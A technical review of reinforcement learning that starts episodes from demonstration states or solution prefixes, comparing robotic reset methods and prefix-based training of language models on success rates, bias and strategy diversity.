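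The researchers tested easy and hard versions of peg insertion, screwing a leg into a table and inserting a drawer. The easy versions restrict the start to a 2 cm square and fix the goal's position, while the hard versions vary both widely. OmniReset reached high success rates on all of them. The other methods made some progress on the easy versions but rarely succeeded on the hard ones. On the table leg, they had moderate success when they started near the goal but made little progress when they had to do the whole task. The starting states in these tests came from the demonstrations, so unfamiliar starts can't explain the failure.

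In a second test, the researchers pushed the object or robot away from a demonstrated state with varying force. Even small pushes sharply reduced the other methods' success, while large ones barely affected OmniReset. The researchers measured each drop relative to the method's own success without a push, so OmniReset's higher initial success rate doesn't by itself explain the result.

A third test used 1,000 starting positions for the table leg. OmniReset succeeded across the whole working area, while Demo Curriculum, the strongest of the other methods, was unreliable even within its training range. According to the project page, OmniReset's range of starting conditions is more than 300 times wider than that of the other methods. This probably refers to area, since one published OmniReset setting places objects anywhere in a 25 by 60 cm region, which has 375 times the area of the 2 cm square.

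These results show that OmniReset's broad coverage beat 100 demonstrations, but they don't show that human start states are worse than scripted ones, because the two sets of start states differed in variety and neither came from people. Yin and colleagues took all the demonstrations from OmniReset's own finished policy to give the other methods examples of near-optimal behaviour.

The start states taken from demonstrations were much less varied than OmniReset's. They came from a hundred recordings of one skilled policy, which makes few mistakes, and consecutive moments in a recording are nearly identical. An agent that starts only from these states gets little practice at recovering from a bad position. OmniReset's script is designed to produce awkward grasps and misplaced objects. When Yin and colleagues narrowed the range of grasps in its start states, OmniReset learned more slowly and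 reached a lower success rate. This experiment changed the variety of the start states without changing their source, so it is better evidence for the value of variety than the comparison with demonstrations.

Human recordings might have worked better or worse than the policy's. Nair and colleagues' recordings include dropped blocks, and Bauza and colleagues' slow screwdriver demonstrations probably pass through many more states than a skilled policy would. People's mistakes could add some of the variety that the policy's demonstrations lacked, but they could also add states that aren't worth practising, which DemoStart tries to move away from.

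The three methods also use demonstrations differently. BC-PPO never starts from a demonstration state, so its failure isn't evidence about such starts. Demo Curriculum, as Yin and colleagues describe it, takes its start states from the demonstrations, whereas DemoStart always tries an ordinary start first and gradually stops using the demonstrations. The comparison also left out Tao and colleagues' second stage, which was designed for wide ranges of starting positions. A direct test of whether human origin matters would run one algorithm from human states and from equally varied scripted states, then repeat both runs with the same number of states but less variety.

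### Why physical robots can't start anywhere

A physical robot has no saved state to restore. Some useful states, such as the middle of a backflip, last only an instant, so nobody can pause the robot there and start the policy. Even for slower tasks, training needs thousands of episodes, and someone would have to rearrange the objects precisely before each one.

The usual solution is to train in simulation and then transfer the policy to the physical robot. Bauza and colleagues vary the friction, object weights, lighting and camera positions so that the policy doesn't depend on one version of the simulated world. They then train a second network to copy the policy using only camera images and readings of the robot's own position. On the physical robot, this network lifted the plug in 97 per cent of attempts, turned a cube to the right side in 97 per cent and inserted the plug in 64 per cent.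 A network trained to copy more than 2,000 successful human demonstrations on the real robot inserted the plug in only 2 per cent. Those demonstrations took 27 hours to collect, including failed attempts, while DemoStart's 20 simulated demonstrations took half an hour.

Yin and colleagues also transferred their policies to a real robot arm through a network that works from camera images, after measuring the arm's friction and delays and adding them to the simulation. The robot inserted the peg in 85 per cent of 41 attempts, attached the table leg in 56 per cent of 55 and inserted the drawer in 15 per cent of 52. They say small differences between simulated and real control are a problem for delicate movements such as flipping the drawer. A network trained on 10,000 simulated runs instead of 80,000 inserted the peg 25 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for one that copied 100 demonstrations.

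The scoring for the three tasks was generous. The robot could retry as often as it liked, and an attempt counted as a failure only if a person had to step in. If the robot got stuck, a script opened its gripper, which didn't count as a failure. The researchers also excluded attempts in which the robot tore loose the parts they had fixed to the table. Still, the robot ran continuously for 25 to 50 minutes without resetting its joints between attempts, so it had to start each attempt from whatever position it had ended up in.

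A policy can also bring the robot to the start state. Tao and colleagues describe Jump-Start RL, a 2023 method in which a guide policy, trained on existing data, controls the first part of each episode and the learning policy controls the rest. The guide does most of the task at first but hands over control earlier and earlier, which creates a reverse curriculum without restoring a saved state. The version of Go-Explore without resets similarly trains a policy to return to stored states.

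Jump-Start RL uses a guide policy to bring the robot to each start state, so the robot doesn't have to be reset to arbitrary states. It still has to return to its ordinary starting position after each episode and then repeat the guide's part of the task. The guide must also be good enough to get close to the goal. If it fails at the first difficult step, the learner never gets to practise the later ones. Tao and colleagues found that Jump-Start RL needed many more demonstrations than their own method on harder tasks, but they compared the two only in simulation, where their method could use exact resets.

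## How do the start states bias what is learned?

In principle, adding start states doesn't change which policy is best. This holds if the agent can see the full state and can make a separate choice in each one. The reason, as Kakade and Langford noted, is that one policy is best from every start state at once, which Agarwal and colleagues credit to a 1959 theorem by Bellman and Dreyfus. Suppose a share w of training episodes begins at demonstration states, drawn from a distribution μ, and the rest begin at the ordinary start, ρ. Training then maximises

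$$(1-w)\,J_\rho(\pi) + w\,J_\mu(\pi).$$

The policy in the theorem maximises both terms, so there is no trade-off between them. Any policy that maximises the sum is also optimal from the ordinary start if w is less than 1. If w equals 1, a policy can maximise the sum and still do badly from the ordinary start, because no episode has to begin there.

The theorem doesn't determine which of several equally good policies training will find, and real training often stops before it finds any of them.

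### When prefixes leave the best policy unchanged

*Reuse your FLOPs* proves a similar result for its method, PrefixRL, which trains a language model on the same problems with and without prefixes, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Like the paper's results on learning speed, the theorem assumes that every prefix comes from a correct solution and that the solutions are realisable, meaning that some policy the model can represent would write all of them with certainty.

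Any policy that maximises the total reward on both kinds of problem then also maximises the reward on the problems without prefixes. To see why, let C be the number of prefixed problems and J(π) the expected number of unprefixed problems that the policy solves. No policy can earn more than 1 on a prefixed problem, so

$$J_{\text{prefix}}(\pi) \le C + J(\pi).$$

The policy that writes all the correct solutions earns C on the prefixed problems and the maximum, J*, on the others. The highest possible total is therefore C + J*, and a policy can reach it only if J(π) = J*.

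Realisability is a strong assumption, because it implies that the model could learn to solve every problem in the set without help. The theorem also covers only the final maximum, and the paper notes that the updates along the way differ from those of ordinary training.

The guarantee can fail when a prefix commits the agent to a poor route. Suppose an agent can turn left or right at a junction. Turning left earns a reward of 1. Turning right leads to a second junction, where right earns 0.6 and left earns nothing. The demonstrator turned right twice, and a fraction w of training episodes start at the second junction. Suppose also that the network can't distinguish the junctions, so it must turn the same way at both. Always turning left then earns an average of 1 − w, while always turning right earns 0.6. Training favours right once w exceeds 0.4, although left is better from the ordinary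 start. PrefixRL uses three prefixed problems for every unprefixed one, which would make w 0.75.

A network that could tell the junctions apart would learn to turn left at the first and right at the second. The poor demonstration would then not change how the network behaves from the ordinary start.

### Too little practice away from the demonstration

An agent that starts along a demonstration spends much of its training near it. When training time is limited, this favours the demonstrated route, or small improvements to it, over a completely different one. Under Resnick and colleagues' maze schedule, for example, the agent did not practise from the ordinary start until training was 70 per cent complete.

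Resnick and colleagues also drew three example mazes to show when Backplay should help. In the third, the demonstration leads into a basin, while the best route goes up and to the right. There is another shortcut on the left. The researchers made these predictions:

| Method | Predicted result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring from scratch | More likely than Backplay to find the best route | Every episode begins at the ordinary start, before the demonstration enters the basin |
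| Backplay | Probably beats the demonstrator, but has trouble beating exploration from scratch | Most early episodes begin on the poor route |
| Behaviour cloning | Worse than Backplay | The agent copies the demonstrator into the basin |
| Random-walk curriculum | Probably does best | Random steps back from the goal are likely to find one of the shortcuts |

These are predictions from the maze's layout, not measurements. Resnick and colleagues tested random mazes, where exploring from scratch and the random-walk curriculum both did worse than Backplay. The prediction for exploring from scratch therefore depends on the shortcut being easy to find by luck.

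Practice on one route can make an agent less likely to find another. Suppose the shortcut begins with three moves away from the demonstrated route. An untrained agent that chooses evenly among the maze's five actions makes those moves, on average, once in 125 attempts. If training has cut the chance of each move to 2 per cent, the agent makes them once in 125,000 attempts. The real difference may be smaller, since the agent may act more randomly once it leaves the familiar route.

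Beginning some episodes at the ordinary start throughout training reduces this bias, and so does using demonstrations that follow different routes. Resnick and colleagues describe the weakness as slower learning of the best policy, which seems right as long as the agent keeps trying other actions.

A learner can also abandon the strategy it was shown. *Reuse your FLOPs* trained a model on prefixes of one solution to a hard problem, many of which mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem. At first, nearly 90 per cent of the model's continuations mentioned it too. That share fell steadily during training, while a strategy based on Dirichlet's theorem, which began at under 2 per cent, became more common. The same change appeared when the model tried the problem without a prefix. This evidence comes from keyword searches on a single problem, so it shows that a model can abandon a prefix's strategy but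 not how often that happens.

### Sharing one network between states

A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so practice from one start point can change what the agent does elsewhere. If the network can't fit every state well, training favours the states the agent visits most. In Agarwal and colleagues' error bound for the natural policy gradient, the distribution mismatch coefficient multiplies the error from the network's limited fit, so poor coverage matters less when the network fits better. To learn the whole of their long demonstration, Salimans and Chen needed a much larger network than most Atari agents use.

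A large enough network can still favour states where it already earns rewards. Qu and colleagues trained a model on one hard problem together with one easy, unrelated problem. The model quickly improved on the easy problem but learned the hard one more slowly than when it trained on that problem alone. This is called ray interference. When they replaced the easy problem with a guided version of the hard problem, meaning the same problem with a prefix attached, the model learned the hard problem faster, although the guided version was about as easy as the problem it replaced.

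The same thing could happen with start states if an agent keeps improving near the goal but stalls at the ordinary start. This would fit the result from Bauza and colleagues, whose robot failed completely when its training included start states it had already mastered. Dropping those states reduces the problem.

Shared weights can also help. *Reuse your FLOPs* trained a model on one problem while showing it a related problem and its solution. Afterwards, the model solved the first problem within four attempts 63 per cent of the time. It solved the related problem 60 per cent of the time, although training had not asked it to solve that one. Training on the first problem alone reached 18 per cent. Showing the model an unrelated problem did not produce a similar gain.

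### Learning the end of the task first

A start point that moves backwards favours early actions that lead to an ending the agent already knows.

Suppose the demonstrated ending earns a reward of 0.6 and the agent completes it 95 per cent of the time, for an average of 0.57. A different ending earns 1, but the agent has never practised it and succeeds only 10 per cent of the time, for an average of 0.1. When the start point moves back to where the two routes divide, training pushes the agent towards the demonstrated ending. The other ending becomes the better choice only once the agent completes it more than 57 per cent of the time, but the agent practises that ending less as it learns to avoid it.

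An agent that explores from scratch can also settle for the first ending it finds, but with a moving start point the demonstrator decides which ending comes first. Demonstrations with different endings reduce this bias. Moving the start point back before the agent has mastered the ending may also help, because the agent then has a weaker preference for that ending when it reaches a point where it could pursue another. Salimans and Chen's method allows this, since it moves the start point back once the agent at least matches the demonstrator's score in 20 per cent of attempts.

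### Missing history

A reset restores the environment but not what the agent would have seen on the way there. This matters when the current observation doesn't show the whole situation. A policy without memory then has to treat different situations alike when they look the same, and there may be no single such policy that is best from every start state.

*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) describes a small maze where four cells look the same to the agent, but the best move is left in two of them and right in the other two. The best policy without memory chooses left or right at random, with a probability of about one half each, because an agent that always moved the same way in these four cells could never reach the goal from two of the possible start cells. If no episode began in those two start cells, the agent would no longer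 have this reason to choose at random. In this maze, the start states affect which policy is best as well as how quickly the agent learns it.

They can also distort the agent's estimates of future reward. In an example from *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025), a place with a treasure and a place with a tiger look equally dark to the agent. When episodes begin evenly across the environment's four states, an agent that always enters learns a value of

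$$V(\text{dark}) = \frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)},$$

which is halfway between earning 1 at every step and earning nothing. By the same reasoning, if a share p of its experience in the dark came from the treasure, the estimate would be p/(1 − γ). A successful demonstration leads to the treasure, so starting only from its states would push p towards 1 and make every dark place look safe.

Salimans and Chen reduce this bias by replaying the moves before each start point, but the network's memory then holds the human's moves, whereas in a full game it holds the agent's own. Another approach is to train the network that estimates future reward with access to the hidden state, while the policy receives only its usual observations. Language models largely avoid the problem because the prefix contains all the text so far.

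### Guidance that is missing at test time

Nothing in a saved game position shows that a person reached it. But a prompt with a partial solution looks different from one without, so a language model can learn methods that work only when it is given part of the solution.

Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, show this with a toy example. A model uses a shortcut with probability θ and a robust method the rest of the time. The shortcut always works on the guided problem and never on the unguided one. The robust method works with probability β on both. The expected rewards are

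$$J_{\text{unguided}} = (1-\theta)\beta, \qquad J_{\text{guided}} = \theta + (1-\theta)\beta.$$

Training only on the guided problem leads to θ = 1, which solves nothing at test time. Adding unguided problems may not be enough to prevent this. With equal numbers of each, the average reward is β + θ(½ − β), so training still favors the shortcut if the robust method works less than half the time. With three guided problems to each unguided one, it favors the shortcut whenever β is below three quarters, and β is usually small on hard problems. The example assumes that the model uses the shortcut equally often with and without guidance. There would be no conflict if the model could treat the two cases separately.

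Some experiments show a similar gap between training and testing. *LANG* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems in several languages, with part of a worked solution in each prompt as a hint. The model earned more reward in training than one trained without hints, but it did worse when tested without them. The lower test score is the evidence of harm, since the higher training reward is expected when hints make the problems easier.

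Agrawal and colleagues compared several methods on models of three sizes. They trained on problems that the model had failed in all 64 attempts, then tested without guidance. The table gives the average percentage solved on the first attempt across three other sets of mathematics problems. POPE is Qu and colleagues' method, and BREAD lengthens the prefix when the model fails.

| Training method | 7 billion parameters | 3 billion | 1.5 billion |
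|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 27.8 | 23.5 | 17.6 |
| PrefixRL | 28.4 | 23.4 | 16.4 |
| POPE | 30.3 | 24.0 | 17.9 |
| BREAD | 29.5 | 22.7 | 17.5 |
| Off-Context GRPO | 31.7 | 25.2 | 19.4 |

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less able to transfer what they learn under guidance. PrefixRL and BREAD did worse than unguided training on the two smaller models, but POPE did slightly better. Many of the differences are small, and the results for the smaller models come from one run each.

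Dependence on guidance can't fully explain these results. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with POPE solved 6.1 per cent of the hard training problems at the first attempt, compared with 1.0 per cent after unguided training. It had learned to solve some of them without the prefix, but it improved little on other problems.

Off-Context GRPO reduces dependence on guidance by changing how much each guided answer counts. It multiplies the answer's contribution by the probability of writing it without guidance, divided by the probability of writing it with guidance. Suppose the model succeeds 1 per cent of the time without guidance and 50 per cent with it. In the idealised version of the method, a success then counts for 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 times its usual weight on average, and a failure for 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 times. The model gets little credit for answers it could write only with help, but this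 largely discounts the rare successes that the guidance was meant to provide. The 3-billion-parameter model trained this way solved only 1.3 per cent of the hard training problems at the first attempt.

Shorter prefixes also reduce dependence on the prefix. Agrawal and colleagues look for the shortest prefix that lets the model succeed at least once, as do Qu and colleagues. When *Reuse your FLOPs* trained only on very long prefixes, performance on unprefixed problems took longer to improve, though the improvement was measurable after 800 training steps. Qu and colleagues found that transfer to unprefixed problems also weakened when they told the model not to restate the prefix.

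Another option is to withdraw the hints gradually. In *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026), this gave an average test score of 62.6, compared with 60.8 when the hints stayed the same throughout training. The result supports the claim that gradual withdrawal helps. It is weaker evidence for the paper's broader claim that models don't come to depend on hints, because some dependence would produce the lower score with fixed hints.

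### Comparison with imitation and reference penalties

Start states influence where the agent practises. An imitation loss directly rewards the agent for choosing the demonstrator's actions. Many language-model methods also use a reference penalty, which lowers the score when the policy moves away from an earlier version of the model. In simplified form, training with each of these maximises

$$J(\pi) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[\log \pi(a\mid s)] \qquad \text{or} \qquad J(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

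λ and β set the strength of the two terms (this β is unrelated to the one in the toy example). The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, π_ref.

Suppose the demonstrator always chose an action worth 0.8 when another was worth 1. If training only changes the start states, the agent can learn to choose the better action every time, provided it tries both. If training adds an imitation loss with weight λ, the objective is maximized when the agent chooses the better action with probability 1 − 5λ, or never if λ is above 0.2. At λ = 0.1, the agent chooses it half the time, however long it trains.

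For the reference penalty, suppose the earlier model chose the better action 1 per cent of the time. The best odds of choosing it after training are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.01}{0.99}\,e^{0.2/\beta}.$$

The agent chooses the better action only about 7 per cent of the time at β = 0.1, but more than 99 per cent of the time at β = 0.02. These figures show that imitation and the penalty, unlike start states, can each change which policy is best even when the agent can represent every policy and explores perfectly. The two weights aren't on the same scale, so the figures don't show whether imitation or the penalty is stronger in general.

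The imitation loss pushes the model towards the human's choices, whereas a penalty based on the original language model pushes it towards that model's usual behaviour. The penalty can therefore pull the model away from an unusual human approach that a prefix introduced.

In practice, imitation has often been harder to overcome than resets. Resnick and colleagues' cloned agents never got better than their demonstrations. Qu and colleagues found that training a model to reproduce human solutions made it memorise them and left it with too little variety to explore. When they stopped this training early, the model could not write reliably in either its own style or the human one. *Reuse your FLOPs* found that imitation before reinforcement learning sharply reduced the randomness of a model's word choices, while PrefixRL preserved most of it.

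A trainer can weaken imitation by reducing λ to zero during training or, as Nair and colleagues did, by copying only the actions that seem better than the agent's own. Once λ is zero, the best policy is again the one that earns the most reward, but the agent may still favour the demonstrator's actions too strongly to find it. Start states can also keep the agent from finding the best policy if it rarely practises anywhere else, so their bias is weaker than imitation's in theory but not in every training run.

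There is less evidence about reference penalties. Qu and colleagues use neither a reference penalty nor a randomness bonus by default. They tested a randomness bonus on hard problems, without success, but they added a reference penalty at the same time, so the result doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

Some methods combine start states with imitation, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. *KnowRL* (2026) lists several that use solution prefixes alongside supervised training, including Prefix-RFT, in which the model continues from the beginning of a recorded solution. If the model also learns to reproduce the recorded part, any resemblance to the human solution may come from imitation rather than from the start state.

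## Do policies started from human states discover fewer behaviours?

Human start states affect which strategies a policy learns. It is less clear whether the policy learns fewer strategies than it would by exploring from scratch, because ordinary training also narrows what a policy does and few experiments count strategies directly. In most available measurements, language models trained with prefixes solve a wider range of problems than models trained without them.

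### How to measure narrowing

A policy can become narrower in one sense while staying broad in another, so each sense needs its own measure:

| What narrowing could mean | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| The policy uses fewer distinct strategies | The share of all valid solutions that it finds in many attempts |
| It handles a smaller range of states | Its success rate from unfamiliar start states |
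| It stays close to the demonstrator | How often it uses the demonstrator's ideas, or how likely it is to write the demonstrator's solution |

Researchers who train language models usually report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Its average score is 50 per cent however many attempts it gets. A second model solves each problem 10 per cent of the time. It scores 10 per cent with one attempt but about 81 per cent with 16.

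*Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025) uses pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts, to check whether training with hints makes a model rely on a single way of solving problems. If it did, the benefit should appear mainly on the first attempt, because further attempts would repeat the same approach. The model trained with hints solved 59.0 per cent of mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 55.7 per cent after ordinary training. With 16 attempts it solved 69.6 per cent and was still ahead. This is evidence against a severe loss of variety, but pass@k does not measure how many ways a model can solve each problem, so a model with one reliable method per problem would also score well.

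The answer also depends on the baseline policy. An untrained policy behaves in many different ways, but almost none of them succeed. In Pommerman, the agent that Resnick and colleagues trained from the ordinary start learned to avoid bombs but had no good way to win, so there were hardly any winning strategies for Backplay to reduce. Qu and colleagues chose mathematics problems that their model failed in all 128 attempts. If a human prefix teaches the model one solution to such a problem, it has gained a strategy, even if that solution closely resembles the human's.

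### Ordinary training also narrows

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, measured strategies directly with a number puzzle called Countdown. The model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target, using each number once. A program can list every valid solution, so they could calculate what share of the solutions the model found.

The model has 3 billion parameters and was trained with PPO. Every episode began with the puzzle and no prefix. The table gives averages over 150 puzzles that were not in the training data.

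| Point in training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of valid solutions found in 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

The early rise probably reflects better formatting, since fewer than 3 per cent of the untrained model's answers had a valid format. After step 50, the model became more accurate but found far fewer solutions. This was only partly because it could no longer solve some puzzles. At step 275 it could still solve 64 per cent of the puzzles it had solved at step 50, but it found only 31 per cent of the individual solutions. A second model, trained with a different algorithm, also became more accurate, but the share of solutions it found fell from 46.7 to 26.8 per cent.

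Zhou and Li then looked for the point in an answer where the model lost these solutions. They grouped solutions by their first number and operation. For example, to make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, both 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 begin with "4 ×". The chance of solving a puzzle through a particular opening b is

$$P(\text{solve through } b) = P(\text{choose } b)\times P(\text{finish}\mid b).$$

Most of the loss came from the first factor, how rarely the model started these solutions. When the researchers supplied openings that the final model rarely chose, its success rate rose from 1.8 to 21.2 per cent. The model from step 50 succeeded 11.3 per cent of the time when given an opening. Training had therefore made the model better at finishing these solutions, even though it had mostly stopped starting them.

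This probably happens because the model learns only from its own attempts. If an opening does slightly worse than average early on, training makes the model choose it less often. The model then practises the opening less and has fewer chances to discover that it can work.

Starting the model after that first choice could keep a rarely used opening in use. However, Zhou and Li supplied openings only during testing, and they used a program to select them. Training from human prefixes might widen the range of approaches the policy uses if they introduce an approach the model rarely uses. But if every prefix for a problem comes from the same solution, training may replace the model's usual approach with the human's.

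### How closely policies follow the demonstrator

Qu and colleagues found signs that a model adopts ideas from human prefixes. They gave the trained model one of the hard problems, which involves inequalities, without a prefix. Like the guided attempts, its solution took the largest element of a set and looked at extreme cases, but it only partly followed the direction of the human's partial solution.

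For comparison, another model was instructed during training not to restate or refer to the prefix. Its unguided solution followed a different path, shared few ideas with the guided attempts, and showed shallower mathematical reasoning. The instruction had weakened transfer from guided to unguided problems, so the ideas that made the first model's solution resemble the human's may also have helped it solve problems without guidance.

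This is weak evidence of narrowing, because it comes from a qualitative comparison on one problem and includes no model trained without prefixes. If such a model had solved the problem, it might have used some of the same ideas. For instance, both solutions used the inequality structure, which could be hard to avoid.

Salimans and Chen's Montezuma's Revenge agent more clearly resembled the human demonstration, which it mirrored for much of the game. Its main departure came about nine minutes into a 12-minute game, when it used the reappearing key.

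Both the training method and the game could explain this resemblance. All the start states came from one route, but the game's locked doors and keys also restrict the order in which any player can visit the rooms. Agents that explored from scratch don't help separate these explanations, because the best one in Salimans and Chen's comparison scored 6,600 points and so probably never reached most of the places where it could have chosen a different route.

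### Keeping or rejecting a strategy in the prefix

*Reuse your FLOPs* tested whether a model keeps a strategy from its prefixes by following individual strategies through training. For each of two hard problems, the researchers took one correct solution and made prefixes containing more than 40 per cent of its text. They trained the model only on the prefixed versions of that problem. They then counted how often a keyword associated with a strategy appeared in three places:

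- the prefixes themselves
- the model's continuations of those prefixes
- the early part of its answers to the same problem without a prefix.

The pool of prefixes stayed the same throughout, so any change in the model's answers had to come from training. On one problem, the Erdős–Gallai theorem appeared less and less often in the model's answers and Dirichlet's theorem appeared more often, with or without a prefix, even though more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem.

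For the other problem, more than 90 per cent of the prefixes didn't contain the keyword, but its frequency in the guided and unguided answers still changed together. So what the model learned after a prefix affected how it began the problem without one, even when the prefix didn't contain the strategy.

These tests are better evidence than Qu and colleagues' comparison because they show a model moving away from a strategy that appeared repeatedly in its prefixes. But they cover only two problems, and a model can mention a theorem without relying on it. They also don't show that the model ended up with more strategies, since it may have replaced one with another. Finally, a model wrote the prefixes, and human-written ones might have a different effect. The model might find a human solution harder to abandon if it has no good alternative, or easier if the solution's style is unfamiliar.

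The same paper also measured closeness to a supplied solution by how likely the model was to write it. When a model learned to solve a related problem whose full solution was in its prompt, its probability of writing that solution hardly increased, which shows that the model had not simply memorised it. The probability of a different correct solution rose more, but this is less informative because the finished model had written that solution itself, so it was likely to give it a high probability.

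Imitation pushes a model more directly towards copying. *Controllable Exploration in Hybrid-Policy RLVR for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026) points out that raising the probability of an expert's solution necessarily lowers the combined probability of all other solutions. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, a model first imitated correct solutions and then trained with rewards, and its pass@64 fell after about 100 updates. But imitation doesn't always narrow a model's range of solutions more than reinforcement learning does. One of Zhou and Li's models, trained by imitation, kept more than twice the solution coverage of a model trained with rewards. The amount of narrowing may depend on how varied the copied solutions are.

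### Behaviours the demonstrator never showed

Resnick and colleagues' Pommerman agent learned to "throw" bombs, which its demonstrator never did. Players can only move, wait or lay a bomb, so "throwing" presumably meant laying a bomb and then kicking it, which one of the game's power-ups allows.

Starting near the end of a game gave the agent a chance to learn that bombs can win games, whereas exploring from scratch had taught it to avoid them. The demonstration states led to a behaviour, throwing bombs, that ordinary training had made less likely. However, the demonstrator was a program rather than a human, and Resnick and colleagues reported the throwing as an observation without measuring how much it contributed to the agent's wins.

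Broad scripted start states leave even more room for different strategies. Yin and colleagues used OmniReset to generate start states, some of which put the object securely in the gripper. Yet in the drawer task, the finished policy flipped the drawer repeatedly and then pushed it into the cabinet, without using a stable grasp. In the table-leg task, the robot picked up the leg, then pressed it against the table to get a better grip before screwing it in.

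With the same reward terms and start-state procedure in both tasks, the agent could use the grasping states in one and ignore them in the other. This shows flexibility during training, but not that either finished policy can do its task in several ways.

A human demonstrator might have picked up the drawer. Many start states from that recording would then have had the drawer in the gripper, so the agent would have practised less with the drawer lying on the table. The agent could still have discovered flipping, but probably less easily. OmniReset's comparison with demonstrations doesn't test this, because those demonstrations came from its own finished policy and already showed the robot flipping the drawer.

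A robot that learns from demonstrations can also succeed from unfamiliar starting positions. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) describes Cago, a method that uses demonstrations to set goals suited to the agent's current ability. The agent explores around those goals, then trains on the varied states it has reached. In tests from 500 unfamiliar start states per task, it succeeded 98.2 per cent of the time when pushing with a stick, 80.6 per cent when taking an object apart and 82.4 per cent when turning a pen in a simulated hand.

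The unfamiliar states in the pen task had much larger measured distances from the demonstrations, but these distances aren't comparable across tasks because each task describes its states differently. The figures suggest that practising around a demonstrated route helps a policy cope with states outside it, but they don't show whether an agent trained without demonstrations would have handled a wider range of states.

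### Solving problems with more attempts

Qu and colleagues' results allow a comparison of training with and without human prefixes. They used the same small language model throughout and removed the prefixes for testing. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions. The hard problems in the table were the training problems, so those rows show how much of the training set the model learned to solve.

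| Training problems | Test | pass@1, without and with prefixes | pass@16, without and with prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard only | Hard problems | 13.6%, 15.5% | 32.9%, 42.5% |
| Hard only | AIME 2025 | 49.6%, 53.1% | 81.4%, 82.6% |
| Hard only | HMMT 2025 | 31.0%, 37.8% | 63.8%, 67.5% |
| Hard plus 1,000 easy | Hard problems | 2.2%, 14.0% | 25.1%, 36.4% |
| Hard plus 1,000 easy | AIME 2025 | 61.9%, 62.0% | 83.8%, 84.3% |
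| Hard plus 1,000 easy | HMMT 2025 | 37.0%, 40.5% | 60.1%, 70.4% |

Training with prefixes gave a higher pass@16 in every row, whereas narrowing should have lowered it. Narrowing might instead appear as a smaller advantage with more attempts, and the evidence for that is mixed. After training on hard problems only, prefixes helped more at pass@1 than at pass@16 on both competitions, but with easy problems added, they helped much more at pass@16 on HMMT. The small AIME gains are weak evidence about the variety of solutions, because scores near 80 per cent leave less room for improvement.

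*Reuse your FLOPs* reports even larger advantages for training with model-written prefixes. On AIME 2025, the lead was 18 percentage points with eight attempts and 28 points with 64. On the training problems, ordinary reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on a small group of problems but barely changed it on many others. Training with prefixes spread the improvement more evenly, and its pass@32 kept rising after that of the other methods had levelled off.

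A comparison in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests the same. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@32 was about the same or lower. QuestA, which puts part of a human solution in the prompt, and LUFFY, which trains on expert solutions, both raised it. The paper's own method, which guides the model more selectively, produced an average gain of 9.2 per cent. The paper argues that excessive imitation held back the two earlier methods. This explanation fits LUFFY better than QuestA, because LUFFY uses the expert's words as training targets.

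Together, these experiments make it unlikely that prefixes generally reduce the number of problems a model can solve, but they don't show whether the model finds fewer solutions to each problem. Researchers could test this on Countdown by training the same model with and without human openings, then comparing the share of valid solutions each version finds.

### Mixing start states

One way to limit narrowing is to keep doing some of the training from the ordinary start. Qu and colleagues use equal numbers of guided and unguided problems, and Nair and colleagues reset only some of their robot's episodes to demonstration states. Ordinary starts give the policy a chance to find other ways to begin, but they don't guarantee it will, since Zhou and Li's models always began at the ordinary start and still lost much of their variety.

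Another option is to use start states that the policy would rarely reach on its own. In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on prompts, 20 per cent of which included prefixes written by much smaller models from other families. The larger model's predictions were less certain after this unfamiliar text, so it produced a wider range of continuations.

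This uncertainty faded after several steps of reasoning, as the model adapted to the other model's text. Shen and colleagues therefore ended each prefix just before the largest drop in uncertainty. If H(L) is the model's average uncertainty about each token in step L, the last step in the prefix is

$$L^* = \arg\max_L\left[H(L)-H(L+1)\right].$$

Across six sets of mathematics problems, this method beat ordinary training in most settings, and its advantage grew with the number of attempts, up to 128. With prefixes from the smallest model, the benefit appeared mainly at pass@128, while pass@1 stayed about the same. Some of the prefixes were misleading and lowered the average reward during training. The gains therefore seem to come partly from starting at unfamiliar points, not only from helpful content in the prefixes. Human solutions might have a similar effect, since they also differ from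 what a model normally writes.

The model's word choices were more varied early in training than under the ordinary method, but the difference almost disappeared later. Shen and colleagues argue that the early period matters most because the model can find and reinforce other approaches before it settles on a few. The higher pass@128 supports this, although it doesn't show how many approaches the model kept for any one problem.

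Researchers can also introduce variety deliberately. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) initialises trainable prefixes from five written strategies, such as splitting a problem into cases, looking for symmetry or trying small examples first. *Hint-Guided Diversified Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) has a teacher model write up to five short solution outlines for each problem, then adds a reward during reinforcement learning for outlines that differ in meaning. Different outlines could still lead to the same calculation, so a fair test would also compare the finished solutions.

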